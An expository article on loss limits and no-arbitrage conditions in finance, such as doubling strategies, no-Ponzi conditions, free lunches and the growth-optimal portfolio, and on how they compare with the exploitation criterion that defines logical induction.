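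Short selling is more dangerous when a trader can't react until the next trading date. According to *The Geometry of Admissible Short Selling in Discrete-Time Stochastic Portfolio Theory* (2026), a trader who must never risk bankruptcy can sell short only if price moves between dates are bounded. A trader with $100 can safely short one share of a $10 stock if the price can at most triple, because the trader can lose only $20. If the price could rise fiftyfold, to $500, the trader could lose $490.

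An integrability condition limits the average size of a trader's positions. In the usual version, the squares of the positions, weighted by how much prices move, must have a finite expected total. The doubling trader reaches toss n with probability 1/2^(n−1) and then stakes 2^(n−1) dollars. The square of that stake is 4^(n−1), so toss n adds 2^(n−1) to the expected total, and 1 + 2 + 4 + … is infinite. The suicide trader stakes the same amounts, so the condition excludes both. A floor under net worth still allows the suicide strategy, but nobody who prefers more money to less would choose it, because it throws money away.

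Like counting expected profits, the condition requires the correct probabilities to test a reasoner's beliefs. It also sets no limit on a trader's debt, as long as large debts are unlikely enough.

Margin rules limit a trader's positions in proportion to its own money. *The Limits of Leverage* (2015) studies a related rule, under which a trader must always be able to sell everything and repay its debts. If selling costs 1% of the price, a trader with $1 can borrow $99 and hold $100 of stock, because selling the stock would cost $1. But if the price suddenly fell by 2%, the trader could not repay the loan. A margin rule therefore guarantees a loss limit only if the margin covers the largest possible jump in the price. The price of a share in a coin toss jumps to $1 or nothing, so the margin has to cover the whole stake, which gives the rule the same effect as a floor of zero.

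| Rule | Allows endless doubling on a coin? | Allows a suicide strategy on a coin? | Allows an open-ended short sale of a stock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Net worth never below zero | No | Yes | No |
| Losses never above M | No | Yes | No |
| Losses never above M × (1 + stock price) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Net worth not below zero at the end | Yes | Yes | No |
| Finite expected total of squared positions | No | No | Yes, if price swings are not too extreme |
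| Margin covers every possible loss | No | Yes | No |

### Why the unit matters

A constant loss limit has to be stated in some unit, such as dollars or euros, and the choice of unit can determine which trades are possible. Economists call this unit the numéraire.

Suppose the dollar value of a foreign currency, the crown, behaves like the suicide trader's net worth. The crown starts at $1, doubles some number of times and becomes worthless within the hour. A trader borrows one crown and sells it for $1. By the end of the hour, its debt is worth nothing and it still has the dollar. But if the crown first rises to $1,024, the trader is $1,023 behind, and the crown could rise further. No fixed limit in dollars allows this trade, but a limit of one crown does, because the trader never owes more than one crown and the dollar it holds always offsets part of that debt.

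Delbaen and Schachermayer give a more careful example, in which the exchange rate never reaches zero. People who count in the home currency can't make a riskless profit by betting on the foreign one, but people in the foreign country can profit risklessly from the same exchange rate because they measure their losses in their own currency.

Yan's looser rule treats cash and stock alike, so it doesn't favor either as the unit. Schachermayer calls the corresponding rule for markets with trading costs "numéraire-free". In *The super-replication theorem under proportional transaction costs revisited* (2014), he describes a strategy that satisfies the numéraire-free rule if the number of stocks involved is bounded, and the constant limit if their total value is bounded.

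The dollar is a sensible unit for a market in $1 shares, because no share is ever worth more than $1. A limit measured in shares of some uncertain sentence would be much worse. If the sentence turned out to be false, its shares would be worthless, and no number of them could cover a debt.

### Debts that nobody repays

When trading has no last day, a borrower can also roll over a debt forever. Suppose someone borrows $1 at 5% interest and spends it. Each year they take out a new loan to repay the old one with interest. They owe $1.05 after one year and about $131.50 after 100 years.

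The debt grows without limit, but its value in today's money doesn't change. A $1 bank deposit made today at 5% interest would also grow to $131.50 in 100 years, so economists say the debt has a discounted value of $1. The borrower's discounted net worth is −$1 at every date. A constant limit of $1 on discounted losses therefore allows the borrower to keep the money, while a constant limit in ordinary dollars eventually forbids it. Without interest, as in logical induction, the debt stays at $1 and both limits allow it.

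This is a Ponzi scheme, named after Charles Ponzi, who paid earlier investors in 1920 with money from later ones. With a last day, the lender could demand repayment and the scheme would fail. Without one, people in an economic model could spend as much as they liked by borrowing. Economists therefore add a no-Ponzi condition, which in its simplest form is

lim inf (t → ∞) W(t)/(1 + r)^t ≥ 0,

where W(t) is the person's net worth in year t and r is the interest rate. In words, the discounted value of the debt must eventually shrink to nothing.

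A borrower can meet the condition without ever paying off the debt. Suppose a $1 loan charges 5% interest, and the borrower pays enough of the interest each year that the debt grows by only 4%. The debt grows forever, but its discounted value after t years is (1.04/1.05)^t dollars, which approaches zero. The discounted payments add up to $1, so the lender gets full value for the loan.

A no-Ponzi condition can't replace a loss limit, because it doesn't limit how much a doubling trader owes before its first win. If traders can spend what they borrow, the market needs both conditions. Delbaen and Schachermayer avoid the need for a separate no-Ponzi condition by counting only gains from trading. These gains must never fall below −a for some constant a, and must converge to a final value. Rolling over a loan earns nothing in discounted terms, so it doesn't count as a gain.

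A reasoner can pass a test that counts only unlimited gains even if a trader leaves a finite debt unpaid. Suppose a trader never repays $1,000. This adds at most $1,000 to what it makes from its bets, so the reasoner fails only if the bets themselves make unlimited money. A test for arbitrage is stricter, because even one cent of riskless profit counts. If a loan that nobody repays counted as profit, every market would fail that test.

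A trader's total debt has to stay finite. A trader who borrowed $1 every day and never repaid it would exceed a $1,000 limit on day 1,001. Infinitely many traders could together run up unlimited losses even if each lost only $1, so the logical induction algorithm also has to control their combined losses.

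## Arbitrage over an unlimited number of bets

Suppose a reasoner sells a share in heads every day for 50 cents, but the coin on day n lands heads with probability 1/2 + e_n. The error e_n is always positive, so the price is too low every day, though the errors may shrink over time. Whether a trader who knows the errors can make unlimited money without ever losing more than a fixed amount depends on how fast they shrink. Finance theorists faced this question when they tried to extend their main theorem about arbitrage from a fixed number of bets to an unlimited number.

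### The theorem for finitely many bets

In Harrison and Pliska's version of the fundamental theorem of asset pricing, a market with finitely many dates and outcomes has no arbitrage exactly when it has an equivalent martingale measure. This is a set of probabilities Q that makes every price a martingale and assigns zero probability to the same outcomes as the true probabilities P. An arbitrage here is a strategy that starts with no money, cannot lose money, and makes money in at least one outcome.

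Half of the proof is the same argument that shows coherent prices can't be Dutch-booked. Every strategy has an expected gain of zero under Q, but an arbitrage would have a positive expected gain, because Q gives positive probability to each outcome in which it makes money.

The other half uses geometry to construct Q from the absence of arbitrage. For a single toss, a graph can show a trader's gain after heads on the horizontal axis and its gain after tails on the vertical axis. At a price of 50 cents, a trader who gains $1 on heads loses $1 on tails, so the available trades form a line through the origin and the point (1, −1). An arbitrage would be a point on this line, other than the origin, with no negative coordinate, and the line has no such point. The direction perpendicular to the line, (1/2, 1/2), gives the martingale probabilities. With more outcomes, the available gains form a flat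 surface in a higher-dimensional space. If the surface contains no arbitrage, some direction perpendicular to it has only positive coordinates, and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives Q.

Coelho (2026), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing, Formalized in Lean 4*, turned this argument into a computer-checked proof for one risky asset over finitely many dates. In 1990, Robert Dalang, Andrew Morton and Walter Willinger had extended the theorem to markets with infinitely many outcomes, provided the number of dates is finite. Delbaen and Schachermayer point out that the 1990 version puts no limit on traders' losses. No limit is needed, because a trader with a finite number of bets can't keep doubling until one wins.

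Under Q, each of the first N coins is fair. Fair coins and biased coins can both produce any sequence of N tosses, so Q is equivalent to P over N tosses and there is no arbitrage. This remains true even if every coin lands heads 99% of the time, because a trader who buys heads could still see N tails in a row. A test for arbitrage over a fixed number of days therefore detects none of these errors.

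### Where the theorem breaks down

Now suppose the coin has a 60% chance of landing heads every day, forever. The price is a martingale only if the coins are fair, so fair coins are still the only candidate for Q. But the proportion of heads approaches 60% with probability one under P and 50% with probability one under Q. P and Q therefore each assign probability one to an event that the other assigns probability zero, so they are not equivalent, and the market has no equivalent martingale measure. Yet a trader who must stop by a date chosen in advance still has no arbitrage.

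In 1981, David Kreps proposed a stronger condition called "no free lunch". A free lunch is a payoff that is never negative and sometimes positive, and that traders can approximate as closely as they like, even if no single strategy produces it. If prices are bounded, the no-free-lunch condition holds exactly when an equivalent martingale measure exists.

Schachermayer (1992), in *Martingale Measures for Discrete Time Processes with Infinite Horizon*, found the economic argument for Kreps's condition unconvincing. The usual reason to expect no arbitrage is that somebody would exploit it until prices changed. But a strategy can come close to a free lunch, in Kreps's sense, while exposing the trader to an enormous loss. Only a rather imprudent trader would use such a strategy, so prices may not change.

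### No free lunch with bounded risk

Schachermayer's alternative builds a loss limit into the definition. A free lunch with bounded risk is a sequence of strategies, each using finitely many dates, whose final gains f_1, f_2, f_3, … meet two requirements:

1. With probability one, every f_k is at least −1.
2. With probability one, the gains f_k converge to a limit that is never negative, and this limit is positive with positive probability.

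A market satisfies "no free lunch with bounded risk" (NFLBR) if there is no sequence of trading strategies whose losses all stay within one fixed bound and whose payoffs converge to a limit that is never negative and has a positive chance of being above zero, possibly infinite. For a market with infinitely many discrete trading dates, Schachermayer proved that NFLBR holds exactly when an equivalent martingale measure exists.

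The 60% coin fails this condition. Let strategy k start with $1 and stake a fifth of its capital on heads each day, until it has at least $2 or reaches day k. It can't lose more than its initial $1. Without a deadline, its capital would reach at least $2 with probability one, so the gains converge to at least $1 as k grows.

Without the first requirement, doubling would count as a free lunch even when prices are correct. A trader who bets $1 on a fair coin could double its stake after each loss and stop at its first win or after k bets. As k grows, its gain converges to $1 with probability one.

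If an equivalent martingale measure exists, Kreps's condition holds. Kreps's condition implies NFLBR, which in turn implies the absence of ordinary arbitrage. Schachermayer's theorem shows that the first three conditions are equivalent when trading dates are separate. The absence of ordinary arbitrage is still a weaker condition than the other three if every strategy must end by a fixed date, as the example of the 60% coin shows.

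### No free lunch with vanishing risk

According to *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, Delbaen and Schachermayer found a market that satisfies NFLBR for strategies with finitely many trades but has no equivalent martingale measure. Their 1994 paper, *A general version of the fundamental theorem of asset pricing*, therefore considers all admissible strategies, including those that trade continuously.

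A free lunch with vanishing risk consists of a sequence of admissible strategies and a payoff g that is never negative and is positive with positive probability. The final gain of strategy k is always at least g − 1/k, so it can end with a loss of at most 1/k dollars, which approaches zero as k grows. A market without such a sequence satisfies "no free lunch with vanishing risk", or NFLVR.

For prices that are locally bounded, which roughly means that they can't make jumps of unlimited size, NFLVR holds exactly when some equivalent probabilities make the price a local martingale. A local martingale is a process that becomes a true martingale when stopped early, at a moment that depends on events so far and that can be chosen to make the chance of stopping at all as small as one likes. An example is the net worth of a suicide trader who fits infinitely many bets into an hour. It is a martingale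 if the trader stops after any fixed number of bets, but over the full hour its expected value falls from $1 to zero.

With the 60% coin, a trader can start with one cent and stake a fifth of its capital each day until it has at least $1.01. If it can bet for as long as it likes, it gains at least $1 with probability one and can never lose more than its original cent. Starting with any smaller amount would only make it wait longer.

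### No unbounded profit with bounded risk

Karatzas and Kardaras (2008), in *The numéraire portfolio in semimartingale financial models*, studied a weaker condition that allows small certain profits. It concerns strategies that start with $1 and never let the trader's wealth reach zero. The market offers an unbounded profit with bounded risk if there is a fixed probability p > 0 such that, for every amount m, at least one of these strategies has probability p or higher of ending with more than $m. If there is no such p, the market satisfies "no unbounded profit with bounded risk", or NUPBR. The highest chance that any of these strategies has of ending with more than $m then shrinks to zero as m grows.

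Without restrictions on which positions traders can hold, NFLVR is equivalent to NUPBR and the absence of arbitrage together. The main idea of the proof is to scale up the bets. If a trader can risk one cent for a 10% chance of gaining $1, it can make the same bets a hundred times larger and risk $1 for a 10% chance of gaining $100. If the risk can be arbitrarily small for the same chance of the same gain, then the gain can be arbitrarily large for a risk of $1.

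Neither NUPBR nor the absence of arbitrage implies the other. If traders must choose a stopping date in advance, the 60% coin allows no arbitrage, but they can make as much money as they like, with probability close to one, by choosing a late enough date. *Criteria for the absence of arbitrage in general diffusion markets* (2023) accordingly treats NUPBR over an infinite period as a separate condition from NUPBR over every finite period.

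Karatzas and Kardaras also give an example of arbitrage without unbounded profit. A stock's price, S, starts at $1 and moves randomly, with an upward drift of 1/S per unit of time. The drift becomes stronger as the price nears zero, so the stock never becomes worthless. One strategy turns $1 into about $1.19 by time 1 with certainty, but the trader's wealth can fall to nearly 59 cents along the way. A trader with $1 and no credit can therefore make the trades only about two and a half times larger, which limits the certain profit to about 46 cents.

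NUPBR is equivalent to the absence of arbitrage of the first kind, which is easier to picture. *Market viability via absence of arbitrage of the first kind* (2009) defines such an arbitrage as a payoff that is never negative and sometimes positive, and that a trader can match or exceed starting with any positive amount of money, however small. A payoff of $1 is one in the endless market for the 60% coin. *Weak and strong no-arbitrage conditions for continuous financial markets* (Fontana, 2013) showed that changing the unit of account doesn't affect whether such an arbitrage exists, but can affect whether NFLVR holds. NUPBR therefore avoids the problem of a loss limit that allows a trade counted in crowns but forbids the same trade counted in dollars.

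No unbounded profit with bounded risk (NUPBR) is a better model for judging beliefs than no free lunch with vanishing risk (NFLVR), because a reasoner who loses at most 46 cents to a trader has not made the kind of mistake that costs unlimited money.

### The growth-optimal portfolio

Karatzas and Kardaras proved that one can test for NUPBR by examining a single strategy, the numéraire portfolio, instead of every possible strategy. They define it as a portfolio with the following property: if one divides any other trader's wealth by the portfolio's wealth, the expected next value of the ratio is never more than its present value. NUPBR holds exactly when such a portfolio exists and its final wealth is finite. It is also called the growth-optimal portfolio, because it maximizes the expected growth rate of wealth.

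In the coin market, suppose a trader stakes a fraction f of its capital on heads, when the chance of heads is 1/2 + e. Heads multiplies its capital by 1 + f and tails by 1 − f. Because capital grows by multiplication, the long-run result depends on the average change in its logarithm:

(1/2 + e) × ln(1 + f) + (1/2 − e) × ln(1 − f) ≈ 2ef − f²/2.

The exact expression is largest when f = 2e, where it is about 2e². So the trader who staked a fifth of its capital on a coin with a 60% chance of heads was already betting optimally, and the logarithm of its capital grew by about 0.02 a day.

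Betting half the optimal amount gives about three quarters of the maximum growth, while betting twice the optimal amount gives almost none because the larger swings cancel the benefit of favorable odds. A trader who bets more than that goes broke in the long run, even though every bet is favorable.

A short calculation confirms that nobody can be expected to overtake the trader who stakes 2e. If another trader stakes f, the ratio of their wealth changes by a factor of (1 + f)/(1 + 2e) after heads and (1 − f)/(1 − 2e) after tails. The expected factor is

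(1/2 + e) × (1 + f)/(1 + 2e) + (1/2 − e) × (1 − f)/(1 − 2e) = (1 + f)/2 + (1 − f)/2 = 1.

The ratio of another trader's wealth to the growth-optimal trader's is therefore a nonnegative martingale, and Ville's inequality applies to it. If both start with $1, the other trader has at most a 1% chance of ever being 100 times as rich as the growth-optimal trader. So if the growth-optimal trader's wealth stays finite, every other trader's does too.

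The table shows three patterns of error. Typical wealth here means the geometric mean of the growth-optimal trader's wealth when the trader starts with $1.

| Error on day n | Chance of heads on day 99 | Sum of all e_n² | Typical wealth after 1,000 days | Typical wealth after 1,000,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | Infinite | $556 million | More than 10^8,700 dollars |
| 1/(2√(n + 1)) | 55% | Infinite | $27 | About $860 |
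| 1/(2(n + 1)) | 50.5% | 0.16 | $1.39 | $1.39 |

In the middle row, wealth grows roughly as the square root of the number of days. Schachermayer uses a similar example, a stock that rises or falls by 1 each day with equal probability and also gains an extra 1/√(n + 1). He remarks that constructing a free lunch directly is challenging in that case. For the coins, the growth-optimal strategy provides one, but slowly. After a million days, the trader still has roughly a 3% chance of having less than the dollar it started with.

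### The sum-of-squares threshold

The growth-optimal trader adds about 2e_n² to the logarithm of its wealth on day n, where e_n is that day's error, so its total growth depends on the sum of the squared errors. If that sum is infinite, the trader's wealth grows without limit with probability one. If the sum is finite, any trader who stays out of debt has probability zero of making unlimited money.

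This result follows from a theorem that Shizuo Kakutani proved in 1948. The theorem applies to two infinite series of independent trials in which each trial has the same possible results in both series. As *Smoothness Estimation for Whittle-Matérn Processes on Closed Riemannian Manifolds* (2024) restates it, the two sets of probabilities for the whole series are either equivalent or "orthogonal". If they are orthogonal, some event is certain under one and has probability zero under the other.

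Which of these holds depends on how much the two sets of probabilities overlap. *A Theory of Structural Independence* (2024) uses a measure of overlap that multiplies the two probabilities of each result, takes the square root and adds up the answers. For a fair coin and a coin with error e, this gives

√((1/2 + e)/2) + √((1/2 − e)/2) ≈ 1 − e²/2.

Two identical coins have an overlap of 1. The overlap for a whole series is the product of the overlaps for the single tosses, roughly exp(−(e_1² + e_2² + …)/2). This product is zero if the sum of squares is infinite, which makes the two series orthogonal, and positive if the sum is finite, which makes them equivalent.

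When the biased coins are equivalent to fair ones, the fair-coin probabilities are an equivalent martingale measure, so NFLBR, NFLVR and NUPBR all hold. A trader who stays out of debt has zero probability of making unlimited money from fair coins. Equivalent probabilities assign zero to the same events, so the same is true with the biased coins. For the last row of the table, a calculation shows that a trader with $1 has at most a 0.14% chance of ever reaching $1 million, whatever strategy it uses.

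When the series are orthogonal, the growth-optimal trader's wealth equals the probability of the tosses so far under the biased coins, divided by their probability under fair coins. Heads, for example, multiplies both this ratio and the trader's wealth by (1/2 + e)/(1/2) = 1 + 2e. The trader's wealth therefore grows at the same rate as the evidence against the reasoner's prices.

If an error survives these traders, no amount of data could expose it with certainty either. Suppose an observer sees the whole endless series of tosses and has to decide whether the coins were fair or had the errors in the last row. The overlap between the two series is about 0.92. If the two possibilities were equally likely beforehand, even the best method would be wrong at least 30% of the time.

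Continuous trading has a similar threshold. An asset's market price of risk is its expected profit relative to the size of its random movements. For a coin with a small error e, this is about 2e. *On weak notions of no-arbitrage in a 1D general diffusion market* (2025) shows that, for continuous prices, NUPBR holds exactly when the squared market price of risk has a finite total over the trading period.

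### What the loss limit changes

Traders can exploit errors that shrink like 1/√n but not errors that shrink like 1/n. This threshold exists only because traders can bet forever but can't lose more than a fixed amount. If betting had a known last date, none of the three patterns in the table would allow arbitrage, and with unlimited credit, traders could exploit all three by doubling their bets.

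Ignoring the loss limit would not let a trader exploit the smaller errors too. Suppose it stakes $1 on heads every day in the market from the last row of the table. Its expected profit on day n is 1/(n + 1) dollars, so its total expected profit, 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …, grows without limit. But after a million days that total is only about $13, and the actual result typically differs from it by about $1,000. The swings keep growing much faster than the expected profit, so with probability one the trader's debts will eventually pass any limit. Reducing the stakes enough to avoid this also reduces the expected profit, and Kakutani's theorem rules out any better compromise.

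Schachermayer acknowledges that the threshold may be hard to accept as an assumption about a stock market. Investors normally expect a reward for taking risks, and a reward that stays the same forever violates NFLBR. The assumption is easier to accept for a reasoner, because one that underprices heads by ten cents every day and never learns from the results should fail a test of its beliefs.

If the errors shrink like 1/n^a, traders can exploit them when a is at most 1/2 but not when a is larger. A trader can still make a lot of money when a is just above 1/2. For example, with errors of 1/(2(n + 1)^0.51), the sum of the squared errors is finite, so traders cannot exploit the reasoner. The growth-optimal trader would still typically turn $1 into about $60 billion, although making most of that money would take far longer than the age of the universe.

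## What counts as exploiting a market in logical induction

Finance theorists can require a trader's losses to stay within a limit with probability one, because an event such as a biased coin landing heads has a true probability. A mathematical sentence has none, since it is true, false, or left open by the axioms, and the reasoner may never find out which. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore define losses and gains without probabilities, by checking what a trader's holdings would be worth under every combination of true and false sentences that nobody has yet ruled out.

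### Orders and traders

A market is an endless sequence of price lists, one for each day, that a computer program can produce. Each list gives every sentence a price between $0 and $1. A trader's order for one day has the form

T = c + x₁A₁ + x₂A₂ + … + x_kA_k,

where x₁ is the number of shares in sentence A₁ that the trader buys, and a negative number means a sale. The cash term c records the money that changes hands:

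c = −(x₁p₁ + x₂p₂ + … + x_kp_k),

where p₁ is that day's price of A₁. In the Goldbach example, the trader's order was −2.47 + 4A − 3B − C, with A for "1 + 1 = 2", B for "1 + 1 ≠ 2" and C for the conjecture. Every order is worth exactly zero at the day's prices, because the cash always balances the shares.

The number of shares a trader buys or sells can depend on the prices. One trader in the paper compares the price of A with the price of "not not-A", which means the same thing. It buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, trading a number of shares of each equal to the price difference in dollars. If the prices are 40 and 50 cents, it buys a tenth of a share at 40 cents, sells a tenth at 50 cents, and makes 1 cent whether A is true or false.

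A small change in prices can change a trader's order only slightly. This rule is needed because sentences can refer to the market, as in "Today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents." At 40 cents that sentence is true and worth $1, and at 60 cents it is false and worth nothing. A trader who could switch abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents would win at every price. Under the rule, a trader who buys at 40 cents and sells at 60 cents must neither buy nor sell at some price in between, and the market can set that price.

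A trader is an infinite sequence of orders, one for each day. The trader is efficient if a program can compute the order for day n in time polynomial in n.

### Plausible worlds and exploitation

A world labels every sentence true or false. It is plausible on day n if it follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not", and labels true every sentence the deductive process has announced by day n. A plausible world doesn't have to obey arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" is false in some plausible worlds until the process announces it. A program can apply this loose standard because it involves only finitely many sentences at a time, but no program can tell in general whether a world is consistent with all of arithmetic.

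Let W(T) be the value of an order T in a world W. Garrabrant and colleagues collect the trader's net worth for every day and every world that is plausible on that day:

{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + T_n) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W is plausible on day n }.

A trader exploits a market if the set of plausible values of its holdings, taken over all days, has a lower bound but no upper bound. A value is plausible on a given day if the trader's cash and shares would have that value in some world propositionally consistent with what has been proved by then. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

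For the earlier trader who buys a share in "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, with the announcement on day 10, the set includes these amounts:

| Day | Net worth if "1 + 1 = 2" is true | Net worth if "1 + 1 = 2" is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 |
| 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 |
| 10 | $5.00 | No longer plausible |
| 1,000 | $500.00 | No longer plausible |

The lowest amount is −$4.50 and there is no highest amount, so the trader exploits the market.

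A trader can also exploit a market by buying shares that never pay out. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten shares of B at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Before the process announces "A or B", the trader's net worth could be −$5 (if both are false), $5 (if one is true) or $15 (if both are true). The announcement rules out both being false, so the trader is at least $5 ahead in every plausible world. If the trader can keep buying at these prices, its gain has no limit.

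### Why the lower bound is necessary

If exploitation required only an unlimited gain, every market would be exploitable. Let A be a sentence that the deductive process never proves or refutes, such as "Peano arithmetic is consistent" when the process uses Peano arithmetic. Suppose one trader buys a share of A every day and another sells one every day.

1. In worlds where A is true, the buyer gains 1 − p_i on day i, so after n days it has gained (1 − p₁) + … + (1 − p_n).
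2. In worlds where A is false, the seller gains p_i on day i, so after n days it has gained p₁ + … + p_n.
3. These two totals add up to n, whatever the prices are.
4. Neither total ever falls, because prices lie between $0 and $1. If both had an upper limit, their sum would have one too. At least one of them therefore grows without limit.
5. Both kinds of world stay plausible forever, because the process never settles A.

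Both traders can be computed efficiently, since each repeats the same order every day. Without a limit on how much a trader can lose, at least one of them would exploit the market, so no market could satisfy the logical induction criterion.

The definition would need a loss limit even if it counted a gain only when that gain occurred in every plausible world. As it stands, it counts a gain in any plausible world, including the buyer's gain, which exists only if A is true, although nobody will ever find out whether it is.

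For example, suppose two traders bet on a series of sentences of the form "The price of this sentence on day n is below 50 cents", with a different day n for each bet. The deductive process can eventually settle each sentence by running the market's program, and the traders wait for each result before placing the next bet. One always buys and the other always sells, and both trade 1 share, then 4, then 16, and so on. The buyer gains more than 50 cents per share when a sentence is true, and the seller gains at least 50 cents per share when it is false. Each loses at most $1 per share otherwise.

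Each new bet covers more than three times as many shares as all of the trader's earlier bets combined, so a win on s shares leaves the trader ahead by more than s/2 − s/3 = s/6 dollars. Infinitely many of the sentences must be true or infinitely many must be false, so at least one of the traders keeps winning larger and larger bets. After each win, that trader has no open positions, so its profit is the same in every plausible world. This version of the doubling strategy beats every market that a program can compute.

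With the lower bound, the buyer and seller of A usually do not exploit the market. If the price of A settles at 30 cents, the buyer loses about 30 cents a day in worlds where A is false, and the seller loses about 70 cents a day in worlds where A is true, so neither trader's losses have a limit. But if the price starts at 50 cents and halves every day, the buyer exploits the market, because it never spends more than $1 in total and still gains without limit in worlds where A is true. The criterion therefore rules out some markets even with the lower bound, and the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues shows that a market can meet the criterion.

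### What the loss limit requires

The limit can be any finite number, because a trader that exploits a market while risking $1 million can divide all its trades by a million and exploit the market while risking $1. Fontana makes the same point about strategies in finance. Early losses don't disqualify a trader, because its worst possible loss after any fixed number of days is finite, and only losses that grow without bound can disqualify it.

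Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that fails in this way despite making a profit every time. It buys 10 shares at a low price and sells them at a high one, then repeats this with 100 shares and then 1,000. Suppose the price of an undecided sentence keeps moving between 40 and 60 cents. The trader makes $2, then $20, then $200. But while it holds the third batch, which cost $400, its net worth is −$378 in worlds where the sentence is false, and each later batch puts more at risk. A more careful trader that holds only one share at a time makes 20 cents per round and never risks more than 40 cents, so it exploits the market.

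The limit also has to hold in every world that is still plausible. A share in a theorem counts as possibly worthless until the process announces the theorem or something that implies it. Suppose the reasoner prices a new theorem at 50 cents each day, and the process announces day k's theorem on day 3k. A trader buys one share in each theorem. By day 600 it has spent $300 on 600 shares that are all really worth $1, but the process has announced only 200 of the theorems. In the worst plausible world, the trader is $100 behind. By day 6,000 it is $1,000 behind, and the loss keeps growing, so the trader doesn't exploit the market even though every share is worth more than it paid.

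If the announcements came on day 2k instead, the same trader would never be more than 50 cents behind, and it would exploit the market. With the slower announcements, a trader can still exploit the market by waiting for each result before buying again. It buys on day 1, gets the result on day 3, buys again, gets that result on day 9, and so on. It risks at most 50 cents and its gains grow without limit, but by day 600 it has made only $2.50.

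### Worst cases and probabilities

The closest condition in finance is an unbounded profit with bounded risk, in which strategies with a common loss limit have some fixed chance of gaining more than any given amount. Karatzas and Kardaras describe it as the possibility of making a considerable amount out of almost nothing, and contrast this with ordinary arbitrage, which is certain to make something. Exploitation is similar, because the loss limit always holds while the gain may be only a possibility. The main differences are these:

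| | Exploitation in logical induction | Unbounded profit with bounded risk |
|---|---|---|
| Where the loss limit holds | In every plausible world | With probability one |
| Where the gain is unlimited | In plausible worlds, however unlikely | With some fixed positive probability |
| How holdings are valued | At $1 or nothing per share | At market prices |
| Who makes the gain | A single trader | Possibly a different strategy for each amount |
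| Who may trade | Traders who run in polynomial time | Anyone who doesn't use future information |

The first three differences make the criterion strict about gains in unlikely worlds, and the blog post *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* shows how strict. Take an endless list of sentences for which the deductive process never rules out any combination of true and false. The first m sentences have 2^m combinations, and exactly one is true in each plausible world. Suppose the prices are coherent and never change. The 2^m combinations then cost $1 in total, so at least one costs no more than 1/2^m dollars.

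A trader works through all the combinations of truth values for one sentence, then for two, then for three, and so on. Each day it sells back what it holds and buys up to $1 worth of the next combination. Because prices are constant, it always sells at the price it paid, so it never risks more than $1. When it reaches the cheapest combination for m sentences, it gets at least 2^m shares for its dollar. In worlds where that combination is true, its net worth on that day is at least 2^m − 1 dollars. These amounts have no upper limit, so the trader exploits the market. If the constant prices were incoherent, another trader could make a risk-free profit from them every day.

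This trader's holdings never gain or lose value when measured at market prices, as in finance. Yet the same argument applies to any constant prices, including those that a logical inductor approaches in the limit. A reasoner who started with those prices and never changed them would fail the criterion.

Because of this example, the post suggests that the criterion may be too strong and proposes two ways to weaken it. One is to count an unlimited gain only if the worlds in which it occurs have a positive probability under some suitable measure. The other is to require the trader's net worth to keep growing toward infinity, since in the example it is −$1 on most days and only occasionally jumps. The second change may not be enough, because a trader could buy one share of a combination at each length as it gets longer and cheaper, and keep them all. It would spend at most $1 in total, and its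 net worth would grow steadily in the world where all the combinations are true.

Finance also has a method that doesn't use probabilities. *Local times for typical price paths and pathwise Tanaka formulas* (2014) describes Vladimir Vovk's approach, in which a property holds for "typical" price histories if traders can make an arbitrarily large profit by betting on the histories that lack it. For example, if a bet that pays $1 on heads costs 50 cents, an endless series of flips with 60% heads is not typical. *A pathwise approach to continuous-time trading* (2016) similarly ignores a set of histories if some sequence of strategies, each with a loss limit of 1, makes infinite money on every history in the set. According to *Pathwise stochastic integrals for model free finance* (2013), ignoring such histories corresponds to assuming that traders can't make unbounded profit with bounded risk.

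These theories treat the prices as correct and discard the histories in which a trader gets rich. Logical induction can't discard worlds in this way, because the trader who buys "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents gets rich in every world that remains plausible after day 10. Discarding those worlds would mean ignoring the reasoner's mistake in setting the price at 50 cents.

### One trader or a family of traders

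In finance, the strategy that might gain $1,000 can differ from the one that might gain $1 million. If logical induction allowed a different strategy for each amount, even sensible prices would count as exploitable. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor learns to price "the nth digit of π is a 7" at about 10 cents on day n, if the digits look random to reasoners with the same computing time.

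A trader's program could include a list of ten large values of n for which the digit is a 7. The trader buys each share at less than 20 cents and waits for the result before using its winnings to buy the next. Each bet multiplies its money at least fivefold, so ten bets turn $1 into more than $9.7 million. The trader is efficient because it only has to look up the answers. A trader with a longer list makes more money while still risking only $1, so there is no limit on winnings across all such traders. But each list is finite, so each trader's own winnings are limited and none of these traders exploits the market.

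Finance can allow a family of strategies because nobody can write down a list of future coin tosses that is sure to be right. A list of ten tosses is correct with probability 1/1,024, and a longer list is even less likely to be correct. The chance of a large gain therefore shrinks as the gain grows, as the finance condition requires. The digits of π are already fixed, so a correct list exists for every length, and some efficient trader has it.

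### Efficient traders or all traders

A loss limit would not be enough if traders had unlimited computing time. Such a trader could run the reasoner's own program to find out the price of the sentence "Today's price of this sentence is below 50 cents" before trading in it. It would then buy one share if the price was below 50 cents and sell one share otherwise. The rule against abrupt changes wouldn't stop it, because its order is a fixed number that doesn't depend on the prices it is shown. It would gain at least 50 cents on every bet, and by waiting for each result before betting again, it would never risk more than $1.

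So for every computable market, there is a computable trader that can exploit it. Likewise, a logical inductor can't run in polynomial time, because an efficient trader could then work out its prices in advance. It has to spend more time computing its prices than any of the traders it is meant to resist can spend.

Finance theorists usually place no limit on a trader's computing power. *A Computational View of Market Efficiency* (Hasanhodzic, Lo and Viola, 2009) instead defines a market as efficient with respect to certain resources, such as time or memory, if no strategy using only those resources can make a profit. In the paper's model, trades by those who remember a fixed number of past prices can create opportunities for traders with more memory. The paper's definition rules out any profit, whereas the logical induction criterion allows every efficient trader a finite profit.

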